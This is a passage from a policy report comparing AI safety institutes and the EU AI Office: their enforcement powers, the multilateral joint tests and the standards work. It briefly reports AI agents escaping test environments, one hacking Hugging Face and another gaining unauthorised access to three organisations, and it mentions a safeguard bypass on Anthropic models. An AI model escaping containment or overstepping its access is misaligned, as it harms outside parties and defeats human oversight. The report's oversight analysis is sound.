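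He also wants specialist private firms to take over some of the testing. He said the institute can't do every evaluation, because someone who can judge whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals may know nothing about teenage addiction. The institute would help these firms reach an international standard. South Korea would then depend more on outside experts, as Canada and India already do. It would still need enough testers of its own to notice when a firm had done a poor job.

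## What changes when the body that tests AI also enforces the law?

The AI institutes of South Korea, Britain, Japan and the United States need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The European Union's AI Office can seek a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover if the developer has refused it access for an evaluation since 2 August 2026. The office can also act on what it finds, and in an extreme case it can require a developer to withdraw a model. But by early December, the only formal power it was known to have used was asking for information.

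### An office that is legally the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. The Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act calls it a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the office in the Act means the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The office's staff do the testing and investigating, but the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, decides on fines.

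The office's main task under the Act is to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. All developers of these models must document them and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use.

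A voluntary code of practice shows developers how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and can expect more requests for information.

In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. An earlier count in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* was almost the same, so the office had barely grown as its new powers approached. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The British institute, which can't impose fines, has more than 100 technical specialists.

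### The powers and their dates

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before that year ended. The law postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the main powers over models. The updated text is in the Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

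| Provision | What the Commission can do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
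| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Order urgent interim measures | 10 August 2026 |
| Articles 75 to 75c | Investigate, inspect and fine over certain AI systems | Amendment in force 27 July 2026 |

The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% maximum at more than €9 billion.

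A separate regulation from July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which helps keep the tests private, as in NIST's evaluation programme.

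The July amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can send inspectors into a company's premises to copy records, question staff and seal rooms. This power is similar to the right of entry that Britain gave its factory inspectors in 1833. But it covers only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research elsewhere.

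### From a suspected breach to a decision

Suppose a developer has released a model in Europe and told the AI Office that its safeguards prevent it from helping with cyberattacks. An outside researcher then gets it to write working attack code. The case could go like this:

1. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, sends the office a reasoned warning. The European Commission's *Article 90* calls this a "qualified alert". A whistleblower or a company that builds on the model could also report the problem.
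2. The office talks to the developer. The Commission calls such technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.
3. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission requests the developer's test results under Article 91. The request sets a deadline and mentions the possible fines.
4. The office consults the AI Board, where the member states sit, and evaluates the model under Article 92. It can do the tests itself or appoint independent experts.
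5. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
6. To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission then decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

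The British institute could begin at the fourth step, often before the model's release, without an alert, a board meeting or a written legal basis. But it would need the developer's agreement and could not go beyond that step.

The fifth step also shows why the EU needs testing and enforcement to be closely linked. The Commission can't order a developer to reduce a systemic risk until an evaluation has given it good reason for concern, so it couldn't use this power without its own testers or access to others.

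The full procedure is slow, but the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first examination suggests that the developer has broken the law. A developer might challenge this power in court, because it comes from the Commission's own procedural regulation, and the Act only asked the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards.

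### Requests, but no fines yet

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 developers received a request, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), although the Commission has not published a list. The office's compliance team has about as many members.

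The cases that may lead to more began that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also got unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

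The Commission has talked about going much further. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Nobody had reported an evaluation under Article 92, a required measure or a fine.

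Four months without a fine is not unusual. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, it opened several proceedings in the first year but imposed no fines, according to Christoph. The Commission's investigation into X's chatbot Grok, opened in January 2026, is based on that law rather than the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

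The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Act therefore does not cover testing. The Commission could reply that a developer of released models must also manage the risks of its testing, especially if the agent ran on a version of a model already on the market. Both readings are arguable, and a court may have to decide between them.

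If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest before release, when voluntary testing is most useful. Under the Act, a company has to inform the Commission once it is clear that a model in development will be among the most capable, but this early warning is much less useful than a chance to test the model.

### Spain's agency, and what it can't touch

Spain made a similar choice at national level when it created an AI supervision agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). Rost contrasts this with Finland's approach, which spreads oversight across existing sector regulators. A central agency can put scarce AI specialists in one place, while a bank supervisor already understands lending and has inspectors who visit banks.

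Unlike the AI Office, AESIA is a national authority and has no control over the most powerful models. Suppose a Spanish company sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on an American model. AESIA, assuming it was the responsible Spanish authority, could investigate the company. If it couldn't get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever the office considered relevant. If a complaint was about ChatGPT itself, AESIA could only ask the office to look into it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the office would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

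A Spanish tester might therefore find a fault that Spain has no power to correct. The British institute has a larger version of this problem, but AESIA, unlike the institute, can pass the fault to a body with the power to deal with it.

National enforcement has also started slowly. By early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the Act requires, and by the deadline that August 14 had designated none, according to Rost. The July amendment then gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. For example, some organisations' duty to assess how such a system affects people's fundamental rights now starts in December 2027.

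### How Rost rates the AI Act

Rost's April 2026 paper, which rated the British institute on six requirements from political theory, put the same questions to the AI Act:

| Requirement | AI Act | UK institute | Main reason for the AI Act's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Strained | Strong democratic basis, but standards bodies decide much of the detail |
| Accountability | Strained | Adequate | Companies mostly assess their own high-risk systems |
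| Corrigibility | Adequate | Failing | Authorities can withdraw systems, but many countries weren't ready |
| Non-domination | Strained | Strained | Civil society groups lack the data to audit systems |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Countries can choose their own design, but many lack resources |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Many bodies share the work, most of them untested |

The largest gap is in corrigibility, as one would expect, since that rating covers whether an outside body can correct or stop an AI system. The accountability ratings are more surprising, because a voluntary institute scores higher than a law with fines.

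Both results are weaker evidence about the AI Office than they seem. Rost rated the whole Act, from spam filters to self-driving cars, four months before the office could enforce anything. The low mark for accountability comes mainly from high-risk systems and missing national authorities. The paper also doesn't rate corrigibility higher because withdrawing a system depends on the member states, but the Commission can act alone on general-purpose models. A separate rating of the AI Office's powers over those models would probably be higher on accountability and corrigibility, at least on paper, and perhaps lower on resilience, because so much depends on a few dozen people.

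### Should the same body do both?

The clearest argument for joining testing to enforcement is that an enforcer can require access to models. Before August 2026 the EU relied on developers to offer access, as Britain still does. Anthropic, for instance, offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at the time that access would become mandatory, "where necessary", once the EU's AI Office had its full powers. A developer can still refuse, but it could now face a large fine.

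The other argument is that findings have consequences. Araujo and colleagues report a criticism that the first institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs companies' consent for access has to stay on good terms with them. The AI Office has less reason to worry that a harsh report will end its access.

The EU's office has far fewer testers than the British institute, and when it gets more depends on the budget procedure. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the supervision of general-purpose models should have at least 160 staff by 2030. Critics of combining testing and enforcement can point to this shortage, but it is doubtful that enforcement powers are the main thing slowing hiring. Japan's institute has no such powers and also struggles to recruit. The EU's problem seems to have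 more to do with money and civil service rules.

There is more reason to worry that developers will become guarded. Under the July regulation, the Commission normally has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Once proceedings are open, documents that a company supplied voluntarily can go into the case file, so a sensible company would have its lawyers read everything before an engineer sent it. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. It is too early to tell how much of that cooperation will survive the first investigation.

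Political pressure is also a danger. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A Commission that wants a trade deal might delay an AI fine for reasons unrelated to safety. The AI Office also works to promote innovation, which creates a milder conflict.

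Giving up enforcement doesn't protect a testing body from politics. The British institute could not fine anyone, yet it lost access to new American models in September. In the same situation, the EU could at least threaten a fine, though the companies might still side with the White House.

On balance, the case for legal powers is stronger, as long as they are used. The objections mostly concern who does the testing, and the Act already allows some separation between testing and enforcement. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, then decide what to do about the results. Developers might speak more freely to these experts, although the experts would still report to the Commission.

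Suitable experts are hard to find. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. In November, researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to strengthen the EU's own ability to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. For now, the most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. The office can demand better evidence, but it needs enough skilled people to judge whether that evidence is true.

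## What do the institutes do together, and who is left out?

Nine countries and the EU compare how they test AI through an international network of institutes. Its members have run three joint tests and published some agreed practices, but the network has no power over developers or its own members. Kenya is the only African member. Ethiopia does not belong, and in July 2026 it became a founding member of a different organisation, based in Shanghai, whose first priority is helping developing countries build AI skills.

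### Ten members and a new name

The international network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany signed the statement of intent in Seoul in May 2024 and were potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. But in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

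The network admitted "government mandated offices" as well as safety institutes, which helped France, Kenya and Australia, since none of them seems to have had an institute in autumn 2024. For the joint tests, Australia drew on outside researchers, including Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

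The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) listed four kinds of joint work: research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, common ways of testing it, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and inclusion, which meant sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

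In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It described the network's purpose as building shared ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do, which is narrower than the 2024 description. The new description doesn't mention reducing risks or bringing in more countries, and it presents public trust mainly as necessary for AI to spread.

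The joint work changed less than the wording. All three joint tests took place under the old name, but their organisers cared more about how to test than about whether the models were safe, so the new name describes that work quite accurately.

### Same model, different scores

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity |
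| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Open and closed models, not named |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Handling sensitive data, fraud, hacking |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same public tests on one open model and compared their scores. The aim was to practise testing together, and the tests were too easy to show much about the model itself.

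| Tester | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The low Singaporean score in maths came from a technical problem. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that their software extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's responses. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no marks, even if its reasoning is right.

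The teams got different reading scores because they chose to prompt the model differently, so debugging couldn't remove the gap. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompt. The British score is closer to what a casual user might get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting. A regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have passed the model in one laboratory and failed it in the other two, so a rule based on a score would also have to specify how to run the test.

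The institutes agreed on more of the set-up in advance for the language test. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages with its Moonshot software, and institutes checked the answers in languages their experts knew. Each language had up to 699 prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or for someone's private information. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, although results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In some languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Mandarin, models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

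Another language model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed 18.9% of the time for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. The higher Japanese rate is surprising, because models usually learn from far more Japanese text than Telugu. It may have to do with politeness, since models tended to avoid direct refusals in Japanese and a grader could misread the indirect ones, but this is a guess. The figures are rough, because they come from a single run per language and most languages had few reviewers.

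The agent test was the largest, with about 1,500 tasks and about 1,200 simulated tools in its main part. In English, the agents passed about 40% of the safety checks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier test of conversations. The two tests used different models and topics, so the gap doesn't measure how much less safe agents are, but it is large enough to be worrying.

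Automated grading also worked less well for agents. One grader's judgments differed from human ones in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%, and in most languages the graders were more lenient than people. Lenient errors are worse than random ones because they make a dangerous agent look safe.

For the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia changed the agents' settings to see which affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so some low scores may reflect faults in the test rather than the agents' ability.

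The United States took no part in the agent test, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, followed up on the test by themselves with a study of data leaks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published the practices its members had agreed on after San Diego. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

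- decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, even when resources are limited
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
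- consider different languages and cultures

Most of this would be good practice in any experimental science, and several points address problems that the joint tests exposed. The list doesn't include a level of danger at which a developer should hold back a model, so each government still has to set one itself.

The members left five questions open: what to test first when money is short, how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, and whether to use risk models. A risk model is a theory of how what a test measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a tester can report that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but not what an attacker could do with that model.

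UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members later published. Singapore recommended realistic test environments and a mix of human and automated grading for whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous biological data or ways around safeguards. France suggested that a tester with little money first ask which decision the result will inform and what result would change that decision. The French advice is probably the most useful for a small institute, because it can rule out a test before anyone pays for it.

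The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July. The guide is mainly for outside testers, such as private firms, who use existing tests and have software grade the answers. It tells them to check a sample of the automated grades against human judgement, keep full records, and look for models that cheat or detect that they are being tested.

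One piece of advice is to split the questions into three sets. The tester tries things out on two to five questions, uses 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and saves the remaining 20–30% for the final score. If the same questions were used for both tuning and scoring, the tester might find a prompt that happens to suit them and overestimate the model.

The split has a cost when a test is short. With 100 questions, about 25 are left for the final score. If the model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is

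√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25) = 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, 16 points either way, which is wider than any gap between the institutes in the pilot. The guide does call the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more.

The guide leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and how to interpret results. It is a good introduction for a new testing firm, but it omits much of what a safety institute does with a frontier model. The members plan to work on agents next.

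### Taking part without running the tests

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three joint tests:

| Member | Tests with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
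| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew between the language test and the agent test. In the language test, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the agent test, they also wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Among the countries that did not lead the test, only Kenya and France added new tasks. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own rules. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan reviewers were among those best placed to notice the graders' mistakes, but they had little control over the graders.

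Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way doesn't give a country the ability to test AI on its own. They want each participant to get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of a joint test, and keep the right to reuse the data and tools. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records don't show that it has its own computing power.

There is a good practical reason for having a single team run everything, though, because the pilot showed how easily separate teams get different scores. The members also found that a common set-up saved time in the language test. It is unclear whether Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't. Canada, a much richer country, had no recorded runs either, and Adan and colleagues accept that both countries may have specialised by agreement.

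A reasonable compromise would be for the lead institute to run the main test and each participant to repeat a small part of it, as Japan and Australia did in the language test. The repeats would show whether the result depended on one team's set-up and give the other institutes practice.

### Ethiopia and the organisation in Shanghai

The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch, and its mission statement has no procedure for admitting more. India has a safety institute but is not a member, although the joint tests covered the Indian languages Hindi and Telugu. China is not a member either. Its closest counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025 and brings together existing Chinese research institutions.

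Ethiopia joined a different body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system. Ethiopia's innovation and technology minister, Belete Molla, signed for his country and cited its AI institute and AI policy as signs of progress, according to Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia Joins Global AI Cooperation Body as Founding Member* (2026).

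The agreement's stated aim is to promote international cooperation and the governance of AI, and to keep its development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Xi Jinping described the organisation as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table".

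SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): building skills through training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. A council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are much closer to the EAII's work on research, training and AI products than to the network's work on testing.

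A country can belong to both bodies, as Kenya does. In August, 13 of WAICO's 37 members were African countries, including Kenya. Most WAICO members have limited technology of their own, and SESEC considers it an open question whether they will shape the organisation or mostly adopt standards led by China.

It is too early to judge, because WAICO has barely started. In November, China became the first of the 38 members at the time to approve the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

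Ethiopia can use much of the network's work without joining, since the guide, Inspect and Moonshot are free, but it has no say in what the members test. Neither the language test nor the agent test included Amharic or Afaan Oromo, so a safeguard could fail in Ethiopia's main languages without the members noticing.

The EAII could check this itself, and a first attempt need not cost much. Adan and colleagues describe how South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages and tested how well models recognised the feelings in them. The researchers had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

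## Where do the mandates overlap, and does the overlap do harm?

All nine bodies compared here run or support safety tests and do or fund some research. Only the EU's AI Office regulates. Overlap in testing is mostly useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. Overlap does more harm when several parts of one government can delay a new model and nobody has settled which of them decides, as happened in the United States in June 2026.

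| Body | Research promotion | Standards | Safety evaluation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Supporting task | Supporting task | Main task | None |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Supporting task | Main task | Main task | None |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Supporting task | Main task | Supporting task | None |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Main task | None | Supporting task | None |
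| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Supporting task | Supporting task | Main task | None |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Main task | None | Supporting task | None |
| France's INESIA | Supporting task | Supporting task | Main task | None |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Main task | Supporting task | Supporting task | None |
| EU AI Office | Supporting task | Supporting task | Supporting task | Main task |

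The marks are judgements based on each body's own mandate and work. They exclude the guidance that members of the international network write together. "Standards" includes voluntary guides, which in Singapore are IMDA's job. Japan's mark for evaluation should change once its institute tests frontier models itself. The research column does not show the largest differences, since Britain funds research on making AI safe while the American centre also helps American AI to spread.

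### Who could stop a new frontier model?

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model next month in all four places below, and the model is unusually good at hacking.

| | Who may test it before release | Who writes the test method | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The institute | Nobody yet under AI law |
| US | CAISSI and the NSA, if the developer agrees | CAISSI, plus the agencies behind the classified hacking test | No testing body, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
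| Japan | The institute, if the developer agrees and once it has a testing environment | The institute writes guides, and companies design their own tests | Nobody under AI law |
| EU | The developer must test; the AI Office's own rights before release are disputed | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The European Commission |

Britain and Japan are the simplest cases because neither has a law in force designed for this situation. In the EU, the Commission can keep a model off the market, but a developer might challenge that power in court.

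In the United States, it is much less clear whether a developer would deal with one set of government testers or two. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 assessments. The June order then gave the NSA the job of deciding which models count as "covered". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests that the new review might build on the centre's existing tests, which would save the developer from repeating them.

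Accounts differ on who writes the classified test. The law firm McDermott names the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, while Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists NIST in place of the Treasury. The confusion may arise because the agencies consult the commerce secretary.

The executive order gave none of these agencies a veto over model launches. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order does not require licences or testing, or give the government any power over launch decisions. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

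On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the government forced Anthropic to pull its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the market anyway, giving the company 90 minutes to do so, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government.

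Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter used export controls to require a licence before any foreigner could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards and get the models to find unknown security holes and write code to exploit them.

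On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The White House needed only to ask OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company started with a small group of partners, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

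The legal basis for the Anthropic letter is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that authority. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

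The letter also cut off access to the models in the other three jurisdictions, the UK, Japan and the EU. For those few weeks, an office in Washington had more power over a release in Europe than any other office did. The EU had been offered access to Mythos only days before the letter, after weeks of negotiation.

The US government may well have been right to act, because tests can miss a weakness that an outsider finds later, and somebody should be able to withdraw a model when that happens. But an export control was a poor way to do it. Toner, quoted in Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), objected that it kept the models from foreign governments just when allies were supposed to use them for cyber defence. The control also gave Anthropic no published test to pass. The EU's procedure is slower, but a developer knows who decides,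 on what grounds, and how to appeal.

The harm in this case came as much from a gap in authority as from overlap. Several American bodies could examine the model, but none had clear authority to stop it, and the government improvised.

### Institutes and standards bodies

Standards bodies existed long before AI institutes. Two of the main ones, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint AI committee called SC 42. Europe has CEN and CENELEC, whose standards support EU law, and the United States has NIST. If an AI institute also writes instructions for testing a model, a company could end up with two documents on the same subject.

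Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, describes three ways institutes could contribute. The first is through cooperation among the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration. The second is through cooperation between the United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories as well. The third is through SC 42, where institutes would advise their countries' delegations.

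Fort rates each route on three qualities. Responsiveness is the ability to keep up with AI and revise outdated standards. Legitimacy depends on whether the people and countries affected take part and trust the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write a usable standard.

| Route | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
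| US and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

The Seoul signatories can move quickly because they are few and broadly agree with each other. But China and developing countries have little reason to follow rules that mostly rich countries wrote without them. A deal between the United States and China would cover the countries with the leading developers and might build some trust between them, but they would probably negotiate in private and without most of the world.

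SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. It had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. It normally revises a standard every five years, which is a long time in AI. Its members are general standards organisations that often rely on industry for technical advice, so companies can gain too much influence. Fort thinks institutes could counter this by advising their national delegations. Most ISO and IEC standards cost money to read, whereas institutes can give theirs away.

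The institutes could combine these routes by agreeing on a test among themselves and then submitting it to SC 42. This would take longer than stopping at their own agreement, but the test would gain wider acceptance. That seems the best use of both routes. For example, several institutes could use a method for measuring data leaks for a year before a committee of dozens of countries had to vote on it.

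The plurilateral route is the only one on which the institutes' own network has visibly done much, and progress has been slower than Fort's "high" suggests. The network first met in November 2024 and published its first full guide 20 months later. The guide does not cover agents. Members have agreed on how to count errors but not on safety thresholds, which Fort gave as an example of what such a group could do well. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged members to work towards consensus on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will handle dangerous abilities.

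Joint work between the US and China looks like the least likely route for now, because the American centre's mandate includes "dominance" of international standards and searching adversaries' models for backdoors. Chatham House did see promising signs of future talks between the two governments, though.

The division of work is clearer in the EU. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for "harmonised" standards, which translate the AI Act's duties into technical detail, and codes of practice fill the gap until the standards are ready. Araujo and colleagues found that in 2024 the EU's AI Office was the only such body whose work on standards fed directly into regulation. Companies there have good reason to care which document they follow, because the right one makes it easier to show that they obey the law.

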